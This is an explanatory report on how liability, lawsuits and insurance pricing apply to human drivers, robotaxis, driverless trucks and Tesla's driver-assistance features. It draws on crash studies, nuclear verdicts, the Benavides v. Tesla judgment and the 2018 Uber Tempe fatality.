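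The driverless cars had 15 of their 24 crashes in August and September, a surge the newsletter also emphasizes. If Tesla's figure of 380,000 miles is right, they drove most of their miles after July too, so crashes per mile may have fallen.

A remote operator was driving in five of Tesla's robotaxi crashes, three of them since January. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company. Remote driving puts a human employee in control again, so ordinary vicarious liability applies.

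### Driverless trucks

Far less is known about self-driving trucks. The IIHS data end in 2024, before the developer Aurora began commercial driverless runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025. That October, Aurora reported passing 100,000 driverless miles without a collision that it attributed to its system. By the same formula, a fleet with no crashes of any kind over 100,000 miles could still have a true rate of 30 crashes per million miles, several times the human rate in the IIHS study.

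Waymo's record can't fill the gap. It comes from cars, and the comparison leaves out freeways, where long-haul trucks do most of their driving.

The same caution applies from one robotaxi company to another, because they use different sensors and software on different streets. Teoh and colleagues state that their results apply only to the driverless vehicles they studied. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes by Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, but Cruise had not published its driverless mileage, so nobody could calculate a crash rate. One narrow finding may carry over to other companies. When Jang removed the dominant operator from the data, the remaining automated cars still rear-ended other vehicles far less often than they were rear-ended, though this is based on very few crashes. An insurer asked to cover a new operator should treat Waymo's results as proof that such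 a safety record is possible, and ask for the new operator's own mileage and crash data.

### Blocked roads and delayed ambulances

Robotaxis can harm people without hitting anything. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department complained to state regulators that driverless cars had got in the way of emergency crews dozens of times. In December 2025, a power cut in the city left Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights.

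Crash rates omit nearly all the problems caused by stalled robotaxis. They include a collision if another car runs into the robotaxi. If two other cars collide while swerving around it, Waymo leaves the crash out of its comparison, because police data also leave out vehicles that nobody hit. Crash rates also don't include a two-minute delay to a fire engine stuck behind the robotaxi, even if somebody dies in the fire.

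Human drivers block roads too, but no one has measured how often they delay an ambulance per million miles, so their rate can't be compared with that of robotaxis. A software fault or a lost connection, however, can stop many robotaxis at once, possibly during the emergency that caused the fault. People injured because of such a delay would also struggle to recover money for it. The family of someone who died in the fire would have to prove that the two-minute delay caused the death, so the operator may never pay for much of the harm.

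## What human drivers' crashes cost employers and insurers

When an employee injures somebody with a company truck, most of the cost reaches the employer through its insurer, often years later. The injured person makes a claim against the company. The insurer investigates, sets money aside and usually settles, and the company pays its deductible. The payment then enters the claims history that insurers read before they quote a price for the next year. A higher premium raises the cost of every mile the company drives with a human at the wheel, so it counts in the decision to hire another driver or buy a machine. (Workers' compensation premiums, which pay for the driver's own injuries, are a separate bill.)

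### How a claim reaches the company

Lawyers who sue a company under vicarious liability often add a claim that it was itself negligent in hiring, training or supervising the driver. The extra claim doesn't increase the compensation for the injury, but it can put the company's personnel files in front of the jury and make punitive damages possible. It can also succeed when the driver is a contractor. In some states, companies can keep much of this evidence out by conceding that they are responsible for the driver.

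A Texas case shows how much a driver's hiring and training records can matter. In 2013 a truck owned by FTS International, an oil-services company, ran into the back of a pickup. The pickup's driver, Joshua Patterson, walked away but later had back surgery and sued for negligent hiring. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Record 'Nuclear Verdict' Thrown Out on Appeal* (2020) reports that FTS had hired the trucker against its own policy, after he committed three traffic violations in 36 months, and that he had signed for training he never finished. A test after the crash found marijuana and methamphetamine. The jury awarded $101 million, including $75 million in punitive damages.

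A state cap on punitive damages reduced the total to $31.6 million. In 2020 an appeals court overturned the reduced award and ordered a new trial. The judges accepted $2.3 million for medical expenses and lost earnings but rejected $24 million for pain and other noneconomic harm, attributing that amount to "the jury's disapproval of FTS" rather than to Patterson's injuries.

The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the trucking industry's research organization, looked for the same pattern across many trucking lawsuits in a 2025 study. FreightWaves' *ATRI* reports that allegations of improper hiring or onboarding were associated with awards 272 percent higher, after ATRI controlled for other kinds of negligence. Speeding was associated with awards only 56 percent higher. Bad hiring may not have caused the whole difference, because lawyers have more reason to search hiring files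 when the injuries are severe.

Plaintiffs' lawyers use a company's own rules against it. A company that adopts a policy stricter than the federal rules and then breaks it can look worse to a jury than one that never had the policy.

### The $40 million Uber award

In August 2023, 23-year-old Emily Normandin-Parker ordered an Uber home from a night out in Newport Beach, California. Her friend vomited in the car. The driver, Vu Tran, pulled into the triangle of pavement between a freeway and a ramp and argued with the friend, and all three got out. Tran drove away and called Uber from the next exit about a cleaning fee. A passing vehicle killed Normandin-Parker, but it is unclear whether this happened before or after Tran left.

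The case went to Richard Stone, a retired judge acting as a private arbitrator, because Uber's terms of service require arbitration. Stone found that Tran had stopped illegally when a safe place was available and had abandoned two passengers he knew were drunk. Fortune's *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver’s negligence* (2026) reports that Stone held Uber and Tran jointly responsible for paying each parent $20 million. *Uber Ordered to Pay $40 Million to Parents of Woman Killed* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the friend received $300,000. The award is dated July 2026, and the parents' lawyers released it in September.

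Uber's main defense was that Tran didn't work for it. Vicarious liability usually covers employees, and Proposition 22, which California voters passed in 2020, lets ride-hailing companies treat drivers as independent contractors. Uber described itself as a technology platform that connects riders with such drivers. Stone ruled that "Prop 22 does not immunize Uber from vicarious liability." In an earlier ruling in the case, Stone had pointed out that the key voter materials covered drivers' schedules, pay and benefits but not the companies' liability. On this reading, Uber can be liable for a driver's carelessness toward a passenger even if the driver is a contractor when claiming benefits from Uber.

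Another arbitrator reached a similar result in March 2026, after an Uber driver skidded into a guardrail and injured a passenger. Homampour (2026), a plaintiffs' lawyer, describes the award in *Uber/Lyft are liable for the drivers they put on the road*. The arbitrator relied on a California law that treats the acts of anyone offering rides with a permit holder's approval as the permit holder's own. Uber holds the permit, so the driver's employment status was irrelevant. Homampour notes that Florida and Arizona classify app-based drivers as contractors "for all purposes" under state law, which probably gives Uber a better argument there.

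In February 2026, a federal jury held Uber liable in a sexual assault case on another ground, apparent authority, according to JURIST's *Uber ordered to pay $8.5 million in bellwether sexual assault case* (2026). Under that doctrine, a company can be liable for a contractor if the company's own conduct led the customer to reasonably believe that the contractor was acting for it.

Arbitration awards don't bind later arbitrators or courts, and Uber says Stone was wrong. But if others agree with Stone, ride-hailing companies will pay for more of the harm that human drivers do, and robotaxis will look cheaper. Damages can far exceed the insurance these companies must carry, which Homampour puts at a minimum of $1 million in California. Stone also found that Uber had received several complaints about Tran's reckless behavior, evidence of the kind that supports a separate claim of negligent supervision.

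A robotaxi would have had no driver to get angry about a cleaning fee. Its operator would still need a way to stop safely beside a freeway for a sick passenger, and after an unsafe stop the passenger's family would sue the operator or the manufacturer directly.

### Verdicts above $10 million

Insurers and trucking companies call an award above $10 million a "nuclear verdict". Marathon Strategies, a communications firm, counted 135 of them against American companies in 2024. Of these, 15 were against trucking and automotive companies and totaled more than $1.4 billion, according to Transport Topics' *‘Thermonuclear’ Verdicts on the Rise, Report Finds*. The count for all industries rose to 190 in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Nuclear Verdicts Against Companies Hit Record High in 2025, Topping $25.6 Billion* (2026). FreightWaves' *SONAR Sitrep* estimates that roughly one in four car-crash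 trials that end in awards above $10 million involves a trucking company.

These cases are a tiny part of trucking litigation. ATRI estimates that state courts had 12,817 lawsuits over tractor-trailers in 2022. About 500 went to trial, according to ATRI's Alex Leslie in CCJ's *ATRI report details trends in trucking litigation* (2026). Even if all 15 of the 2024 verdicts were in truck cases, there would be about one for every 850 state lawsuits.

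An average of the largest cases is therefore a poor guide to the usual one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cites 154 trucking verdicts and settlements from 2020 to 2023 in which winning plaintiffs received over $27 million on average, before any reductions. DC Courts' *Auto Collision Jury Trial Verdicts* (2026) lists all three car-crash verdicts for plaintiffs in Washington's local trial court in 2025, which were for $120,000, $892,700 and $1 million. Trucks do more damage than cars, and three verdicts are a very small sample, but they were not selected for their size.

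Trends in large verdicts are just as hard to measure. ATRI's best-known figure, repeated in FleetOwner's *Fleets Explained*, is a 967 percent rise in the average verdict from 2010 to 2018, but the averages behind it, $2.3 million and $22.3 million, give a rise of about 867 percent. In ATRI's newer study, the upper half of trucking awards grew by 5.7 percent a year from 2014 to 2023, which compounds to about 56 percent over eight years. The periods differ, but not by enough to explain that gap. A few enormous verdicts can greatly raise the average of a small sample.

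A fixed threshold also exaggerates growth. If the value of an injury worth $8 million today grew 5.7 percent a year, it would exceed $10 million in just over four years. A verdict for it would then count as nuclear even if juries had become no more generous in real terms.

Some widely repeated figures aren't specific to trucking. Cannon (2025), in an article on trucking companies titled *Frequency of lawsuits, size of jury verdicts against motor carriers rising*, gives a median of $36 million for nuclear verdicts in 2022. That median covers every field of injury law, according to NEFI's *ATRI Publishes Analysis Of Growing Crash Truck Litigation Awards* (2026).

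A verdict can also be reduced or overturned before it is paid. The FTS award shrank by more than two-thirds before the appeals court threw it out. In June 2025 the Texas Supreme Court overturned a 2018 verdict of about $90 million against Werner Enterprises, one of the country's largest trucking companies. A pickup had skidded across an icy interstate median into the path of a Werner truck, and the court held that the truck driver's conduct was not the legal cause of the injuries. Reversals tend to get less news coverage than the original verdicts.

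Most companies settle, often confidentially. ATRI found that settlements were lower than verdicts when the award was $5 million or more, but higher when it was under $1 million. Leslie explains that in the smaller cases, insurers pay extra to avoid the cost of a trial and the risk that a modest claim ends in a very large verdict. Large verdicts therefore affect many companies that never go to trial, because both sides negotiate with the worst case in mind.

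### Lawsuit abuse or careless companies?

The trucking industry blames the legal system for these costs. ATRI criticizes investors who fund lawsuits for a share of the award, and plaintiffs who claim the original amount of a medical bill even when the provider accepted less. *Roadblock*, from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform, also criticizes inflated billing through medical referral networks and a vague standard of care for truckers. ATRI also complains, according to Cannon, that non-medical damages were up to ten times the medical bills in more than 80 percent of verdicts above $1 million. This is weaker evidence of excessive awards than it sounds, because non-medical damages include lost earnings and a person who dies at the scene leaves almost no medical bills.

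FreightWaves' *Plaintiffs’ attorneys* reports that the Academy of Truck Accident Attorneys responded to ATRI's 2020 study by blaming negligent trucking companies, not large verdicts, for driving firms out of business. In *Debunking the Myths of ATRI's “Nuclear Verdict” Report* (2021), the Truck Safety Coalition, an advocacy group, accused the same study of exaggeration and misinformation.

Each side has money or a cause at stake, and ATRI's own results partly support the lawyers, since drug use and improper hiring are associated with the largest awards. The two accounts can both be true of the same case. FTS hired a driver its policy excluded, and the jury awarded $24 million on evidence the appeals court considered thin.

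An employer's best response depends on which account is closer to the truth. If large awards mostly follow bad management, a company can reduce them by hiring and training more carefully, and keep its drivers. If they mostly reflect juries' dislike of trucking companies, better hiring helps less and the company needs to have fewer crashes. Automation might reduce crashes, but the owner of a driverless truck would face the same juries.

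### From premiums to the fleet budget

Average premiums for liability and cargo cover reached 10.6 cents a mile in 2025, according to ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026). Small companies pay far more. The 2024 figures below come from CCJ's *High deductibles vs. low coverage* and are for liability cover alone. Less-than-truckload companies combine several customers' freight in one trailer and tend to be large.

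| Fleet | Year | Premium per mile |
|---|---|---|
| All fleets | 2025 | 10.6 cents |
| More than 1,000 trucks | 2025 | 7.6 cents |
| Less-than-truckload companies | 2025 | 5.6 cents |
| 101 to 250 trucks | 2024 | 10.4 cents |
| 25 trucks or fewer | 2024 | 20.3 cents |

Large fleets' low premiums understate what crashes cost them, because these companies pay more claims themselves. On top of premiums, fleets with more than 1,000 trucks spent 5.4 cents a mile on deductibles and self-insurance and 3.6 cents on litigation, for a total of 16.6 cents.

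The average truck covered 85,991 miles in 2025, so the average premium was about $9,100 per truck, and a large fleet's full cost of crashes was about $14,300. ATRI (2025) calculated that drivers' wages came to 77.9 cents a mile in 2023, or about $67,000 over the same distance. A machine that never crashed would therefore save a large fleet less than a quarter as much on crashes as on wages. Crash costs can tip a close decision, but on these figures they are a weak reason to replace a driver and a much better reason to buy automatic braking. In a separate study of insurance costs, ATRI (2026) found that six safety technologies were associated with lower liability losses per mile.

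That study also found that liability premiums rose 18.6 percent from 2021 to 2024 while crash rates for heavy trucks fell 2.6 percent. Fleets' liability losses per mile rose 33 percent, so each crash was costing more. Companies usually buy insurance in layers, with one policy paying the first few million dollars of a claim and others paying above that. Premiums rose most for the upper layers, by 34 percent for coverage from $5 million to $10 million and 45 percent for coverage from $10 million to $15 million. Only very large claims reach those layers, so this is the best evidence that big verdicts and settlements raise premiums even for companies that have never had one.

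The rise looks less dramatic over a longer period. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Truck Crash Rates Are Down. So Why Do Insurance Costs Keep Rising?* reports that insurance costs rose nearly 38 percent from 2015 to 2024, while consumer prices rose about 32 percent. But some fleets limited their costs by buying less cover, so the price of the same cover rose faster. Besides lawsuits, FreightWaves' *ATRI documents big jump in insurance premiums* cites distracted driving and an influx of inexperienced truckers in the early 2020s as causes. Despite higher premiums, insurers have lost money on commercial motor cover in nine of the last ten years.

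Employers and insurers never cover many victims' losses. The federal minimum for truck liability insurance has been $750,000 since the 1980s, as Clark points out from the industry's side in *How nuclear verdicts and litigation abuse are threatening trucking’s survival*. Consumer prices have roughly tripled since the mid-1980s. A two-truck company with minimum cover may go bankrupt if it causes a $5 million injury, so its owner, like an underinsured motorist, has little financial reason to pay for a safer vehicle.

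### How insurers price a software driver

An insurer sets a premium by estimating how often a vehicle will cause claims and how much each will cost, then adding expenses and a margin for risk. Insurers have decades of claims data on human drivers but very little on a new automated fleet, and the safer the fleet is, the fewer claims they have to base an estimate on.

When actuaries have little data on a fleet, they blend its own record with a benchmark. One textbook rule gives the fleet's record a weight of √(*n*/1,082), where *n* is its number of claims, and gives the benchmark the rest. If an automated fleet has had 10 claims over a distance in which human drivers would have had 100, its record gets a weight of about 0.10. The insurer therefore prices for about 91 claims, a 9 percent discount for a fleet with 90 percent fewer claims. At the same claim rate, the fleet would need about 270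 claims to reach a weight of one-half, over a distance in which human drivers would have had 2,700. Insurers can also use simulations, near misses and test results, but they have to decide how far to trust them.

An insurer could charge a lot to cover an automated fleet that it believes to be much safer than human drivers, because one software fault can cause many crashes in the same year. Human drivers make their mistakes mostly independently, so a large insurer's yearly total is steady. In an invented example, if 10,000 human-driven vehicles each have a 5 percent chance of a claim in a year, the insurer expects 500 claims, and even a once-in-a-century year brings only about 550. Suppose that 10,000 automated vehicles normally cause 100 claims a year, but that each year there is a 1 percent chance of a faulty update that causes 2,000 more. The average is just 120, but the once-in-a-century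 year brings 2,100. The insurer must hold capital or buy reinsurance against that year, and it passes the cost on.

A motor policy covers the people who drive and own a vehicle, and a product policy covers its maker. When a human is driving, nearly every claim goes to the motor insurer. After a crash in automated mode, the motor insurer can argue that the software was defective, while the maker's insurer can blame poor maintenance or a bad decision to send the vehicle out. The maker often owns the data that could settle the dispute. Until the two insurers know how such disputes will end, both may charge premiums to cover the same crash. Some legislatures have therefore made the motor insurer pay first and recover the money from the maker afterwards.

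Minimum coverage requirements can also widen the gap between what human drivers and automated-car companies pay for the harm they cause. California requires companies that test automated cars on its roads to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, many times what it requires of a private motorist. This protects victims, but it also makes the companies pay for harm that an underinsured human driver would leave others to pay for.

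### Half price for Tesla's miles

At least one insurer already charges less when software drives. In January 2026 Lemonade, a digital insurance company, began offering Tesla owners in Arizona about 50 percent off the per-mile rate while the car's Full Self-Driving feature is on. It extended the offer to Oregon in February. The car needs suitable hardware, and the owner must let Lemonade collect data from Tesla showing whether a person or the software drove each mile. According to Claims Journal (2026), Lemonade's pricing model also estimates risk by software version. This is a sensible way to handle faulty updates, because a new version can change the risk of every car overnight.

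Halving the per-mile rate for miles driven by software cuts the total bill by less than half. Lemonade's pay-per-mile customers pay a monthly base rate plus a few cents a mile, according to NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026* (2026). With a hypothetical base rate of $40 and 6 cents a mile, someone who drives 1,000 miles a month would pay $100. If the software drove half of those miles at 3 cents each, the bill would fall to $85.

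Despite its name, Full Self-Driving in these cars is driver assistance, as Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026) describes it. Lemonade's discount therefore applies to a person and a machine driving together, and gives customers no incentive to go without a human driver.

The evidence behind the discount is also thin. Lemonade's *Every mile your Tesla drives itself is twice as safe* cites Tesla's own figure of seven times fewer major collisions, or an 86 percent reduction. Owners may use the feature mostly on easy roads and switch it off when driving gets difficult, and either habit would make the software look safer than it is. Lemonade offers only 50 percent off, so it already credits the software with much less than Tesla claims. Tesla's own insurance business, which presumably has the best data, offers up to 10 percent off for using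 the feature, according to Electrek. The two discounts aren't strictly comparable because the policies are structured differently, but insurers clearly don't yet agree on how much less to charge for a mile driven by software.

### Will human drivers become uninsurable?

Many people predict that human driving will become a luxury once machines are safer, because nobody will insure it at a reasonable price. One argument for this is that careful drivers may leave the insurance pool, raising the average cost of covering the rest. Suppose 80 careful drivers each cost an insurer $500 a year and 20 risky ones each cost $2,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart must charge everyone $800. If 60 of the careful drivers switch to automated cars, the average cost rises to $1,250, which gives the remaining careful drivers a stronger reason to switch.

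But insurers can increasingly use cameras and vehicle data to tell careful drivers from risky ones, so they can keep charging a careful driver about $500 regardless of which other drivers leave. Every state has a way to cover drivers whom ordinary insurers refuse, though often at a high price.

A human driver's expected claims could fall as automation spreads, because some of the surrounding vehicles will be better at avoiding collisions. IIHS found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40 percent less often than human-driven ones. If automated vehicles made up half of traffic and avoided 40 percent of all the crashes that human drivers would otherwise cause with them, each human driver would cause 20 percent fewer crashes without driving any better. The reduction could be smaller, since automated vehicles may be less able to avoid other types of crashes.

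Truckers learned between 2021 and 2024 that fewer crashes don't guarantee lower premiums. A 25 percent rise in the average claim would cancel out a 20 percent fall in crashes. If claims grew as fast as the upper half of trucking awards in ATRI's data, that rise would take about four years. Claims might grow even faster if juries compared human drivers with machines and became less tolerant of ordinary mistakes. So far, Lemonade charges customers less for miles driven by software and its normal rate for miles they drive themselves.

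Higher insurance premiums could strain trucking companies well before their drivers became uninsurable. Liability insurance already takes nearly 5 percent of revenue at fleets with 25 trucks or fewer, so a doubling of premiums would threaten many of them. For the average fleet, a doubling would add about $9,100 a year to the cost of each truck with a human driver. An automated truck with a cheaper policy would gain that much of a cost advantage.

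## Lawsuits against makers of automated driving systems

Employers and their insurers pay for most of the crashes that employees cause. When software does some of the driving, an injured person can also sue the company that made the software, but must prove that the product was defective. That requires engineers and vehicle data, and often takes years. Few of these cases reach a jury. The most important so far, *Benavides v. Tesla*, ended in a $243 million judgment against Tesla for a crash that happened while the driver was looking for his phone.

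### A dropped phone in Key Largo

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He had turned on Autopilot, a Level 2 feature that steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. Autopilot's maximum speed on such roads is 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was badly hurt.

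The car's data showed that it had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm for them and did not brake, according to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). About a minute earlier, the display had warned McGee that cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. Each lockout lasted only until the end of the drive, so McGee would pull over, put the car in park and start again, on average within two and a half minutes.

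McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking, and later settled with the victims. Benavides's estate and Angulo also sued Tesla. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed their claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, but let a jury decide whether the design and the warnings were defective.

### Proving a design defect

Florida courts use two tests for a defective design, and a plaintiff can rely on either or both. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced a foreseeable risk and show that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

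Both are strict liability tests, but the plaintiff still needs expert testimony and must show that the defect was a substantial cause of the injury. Under Florida law, courts also judge a product by the technology available when it was made, so a 2019 car isn't defective just because a 2026 car is better.

The plaintiffs argued that the Model S lacked three features.

| Missing feature | Plaintiffs' argument | Answer from Tesla or its supporters |
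|---|---|---|
| A limit on where Autopilot works | The manual said the steering feature was for highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed it on Card Sound Road | Industry guidance left drivers to decide when to use a Level 2 feature |
| A camera that monitors the driver | Autopilot checked attention by measuring force on the steering wheel, which plainly wasn't keeping McGee attentive | Cameras were not standard in 2019, and a maker need not prevent every misuse |
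| Braking for hazards outside the lane | The car detected the Tahoe and did nothing | No car in 2019 would have stopped, and more sensitive braking causes false stops |

The risk-utility test suits the first feature best, because the alternative design already existed. General Motors restricted its Super Cruise system to roads it could handle. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but can't regulate carmakers, had recommended that Tesla and five other companies adopt such limits and better ways of sensing whether drivers were paying attention. The braking claim was weaker, because neither of the plaintiffs' experts would say definitively that the automatic emergency brake was defective.

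The consumer-expectations test depends on what buyers believed. Tesla had stated in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had said the radar would make the car brake for any large, dense object, even an alien spaceship. McGee testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. In Tesla's own survey in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7 percent) thought a car with Autopilot could drive itself. That small share helps Tesla if the question is what an ordinary consumer believed, but it also shows that the company could foresee some drivers making this mistake.

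Causation was harder to prove. McGee could have dropped his phone in any car, and people run that stop sign without Autopilot. The plaintiffs' engineer, Alan Moore, argued that a one-week ban after each lockout would have prevented the crash. McGee had already been locked out once on that drive, so a ban would have left him steering for himself. Otherwise, Moore said, the threat of a ban would have made McGee pay attention, because he used Autopilot for at least 84 percent of his driving time.

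Tesla replied that longer bans would have changed the timing of every earlier lockout, so nobody could know whether a lockout would have been in force that day. Bloom called this persuasive but ruled that an expert doesn't need to be certain, and left the jury to decide how much weight to give the theory. Moore's evidence that bans change behavior came partly from undocumented conversations with Tesla owners, which are weak support, but it helped him that Tesla had since adopted a one-week suspension.

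### Proving a failure to warn

A product can also be defective because its warnings are inadequate. The plaintiff has to show that the warning was inadequate and that this caused the injury. A maker has no duty to warn of a danger that is obvious or that the user already knows about. The claim usually fails if the user never read the warning, because better wording would not have helped. An exception applies when the maker's own fault kept the user from reading it.

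Tesla relied on both defenses. It argued that every driver knows to watch the road, and McGee had admitted that this was his job. Bloom thought the danger at issue was instead relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and that reasonable people could disagree about whether that danger was obvious. McGee had called Autopilot a "copilot", and Bloom compared him to a ship's captain, who is responsible for the voyage but still expects the first mate to step in.

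Tesla said McGee had not read the manual's warnings. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that the claim survived partly because drivers might struggle to find information about Autopilot's risks in the manual, which Tesla supplied on the car's touchscreen.

Warnings can also hurt the company that writes them. By stating in its manual that the steering feature was only for highways, Tesla gave the plaintiffs good evidence that it knew the feature wasn't suitable for other roads. A jury can then ask why Tesla didn't program the software to limit the feature to highways.

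### What Tesla owes

The jury reached its verdict on August 1, 2025. *Tesla's “Nuclear” Verdict*, an analysis by the law firm Hanson Bridgett, reports that the jury valued the loss of Benavides at $59 million and Angulo's injuries at $70 million, a total of $129 million. It assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. The $42.6 million in compensation cited in many news reports is therefore only Tesla's share. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the judgment to $242.6 million.

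If McGee had been driving for work, his employer could have been vicariously liable for the other 67 percent, or about $86 million.

In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August.

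The punitive damages are the most vulnerable part of the judgment. Florida allows them only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business law group, points out in a brief for Tesla that the jury heard only strict liability claims, which don't require fault. In 2025 a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, a suit by a dead driver's estate, because Autopilot met industry standards and Tesla had warned against misusing it. The facts were similar. According to the opinion, reproduced in Hall Approved's *Florida District Courts of Appeal, 2025* (2025), the driver had set the cruise control 14 mph above the speed limit, and the car detected no input from him in the last eight seconds.

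Judge Bloom ruled before trial that the jury could consider punitive damages, because the evidence would let a reasonable jury find that Tesla "acted in reckless disregard of human life" (Fortune, 2025).

The two sides also disagree about a Florida law that caps punitive damages at three times compensation. Bloom applied it to the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. Tesla's supporters would apply it to Tesla's $42.6 million share, which allows up to $127.7 million. They cite a 2023 case in which the Florida Supreme Court used a tobacco company's 50 percent share of a $300,000 award to judge whether the punishment was proportionate. This argument looks strong. They also argue that the Constitution may limit punitive damages to the same amount as compensation when compensation is large.

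| Possible result of the appeal | Punitive damages | Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment upheld | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Three times Tesla's share | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $0 | $42.6 million |
| Judgment for Tesla | $0 | $0 |

The appeals court could also order a new trial. Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the first trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Excluding legal fees, Tesla would pay less than that only under the last two results in the table.

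### Would the verdict discourage safer cars?

In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), four business groups, including a trade association for insurers, call the verdict an "innovation tax". Their best point is that Tesla could have limited its liability by selling the car without driver assistance, even though such features can save lives, because the plaintiffs claimed only that cars with Autopilot need the three missing features, not that every car does. The groups add that juries judge old designs with hindsight, and that makers who fear lawsuits will add so many warnings that drivers ignore them.

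The plaintiffs answer that a maker must guard against foreseeable carelessness, and that Tesla's marketing encouraged carelessness like McGee's. Tesla had recorded his misuse for months without seriously restricting him. The plaintiffs say they were asking for a far less deadly car, not a perfect one. Their marketing argument has gaps, though. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's statements, and he said Musk had not influenced his decision to buy the car. Hanson Bridgett notes that the court criticized the plaintiffs' lawyers for taking some of Musk's statements out of context.

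The business groups are right that the same crash in a car without Autopilot would probably have cost the carmaker nothing. The hypothetical truck fleet had the same problem, with automation raising the maker's share of crash costs from 5 to 100 percent. In this case, Tesla's share reached 33 percent even though a human was still responsible for the driving.

But Tesla could have reduced that risk without withdrawing Autopilot by restricting it to suitable roads, as General Motors had done with its own system. The deterrence argument is more convincing for out-of-lane braking, where there was no comparable product to copy and false stops are themselves dangerous. Manufacturers also can't reliably avoid lawsuits by leaving technology out, since plaintiffs sue over vehicles that lack collision avoidance systems too.

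The effect of a punitive award also depends on the company's size. Hanson Bridgett cites estimates that Tesla is worth about $1 trillion. The punitive award was about 0.02 percent of that, but the same award could bankrupt a startup.

### What settlements hide

According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, Tesla won the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking. *Benavides* was the first such trial in which the victim was a bystander, so Tesla couldn't blame the person who was suing.

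Since losing that case, Tesla has settled at least two more lawsuits over deaths. One concerned Johna Story, who was directing traffic around an earlier accident on an Arizona highway in 2023 when a Tesla using Full Self-Driving hit her in blinding sun glare. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) describes hers as the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation. The other concerned Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a fire truck on a California freeway in 2023. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* reports that Tesla settled in September 2026, after a judge called the name Autopilot "plausibly misleading" and ruled that a jury could consider Musk's statements.

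Tesla did not disclose the terms of either settlement. It may have paid small sums to avoid the cost of a trial, or more than the $60 million it once refused to pay. Insurers need to know the amounts to price this kind of risk.

Settling before trial can also keep a company's internal records from the public. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the *Benavides* judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher retrieved it. This might never have come out if the case had settled early. A confidential settlement doesn't hide everything, however. NHTSA opened an investigation of Full Self-Driving after Story's death and continued it after her daughter settled.

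The cases that reach a verdict are also an unrepresentative sample. If Tesla now settles the claims it expects to lose and takes only the others to trial, it will win a larger share of its jury trials even if its cars become no safer.

### The safety operator in Tempe

People other than the driver can also take the blame for a machine's failure. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night. It was the first recorded pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. The software was driving, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed.

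The system detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact. It classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and predicted a different path each time. It determined that the car needed to brake hard 1.3 seconds before the impact. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the software was driving, to prevent erratic stops, and had not designed the system to alert the operator. Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, although some employees were concerned about staying alert alone.

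The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and police concluded that the crash was "entirely avoidable". Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the operator with negligent homicide. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Vicarious liability is a rule of accident law, so it could have made Uber pay for the operator's carelessness but not made it criminally liable for her conduct. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, so no jury decided how to divide the fault between the operator, who wasn't watching the road, and Uber, which had disabled the car's automatic emergency braking.

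### When nobody is driving

The companies behind a driverless car can't use the defense that worked best for Tesla, because there is no driver who dropped a phone or ignored a warning and could be assigned 67 percent of the fault. On the *Benavides* figures, those companies would have owed the whole $129 million. Florida's cap would then have allowed $387 million in punitive damages, even on the reading that Tesla's supporters prefer.

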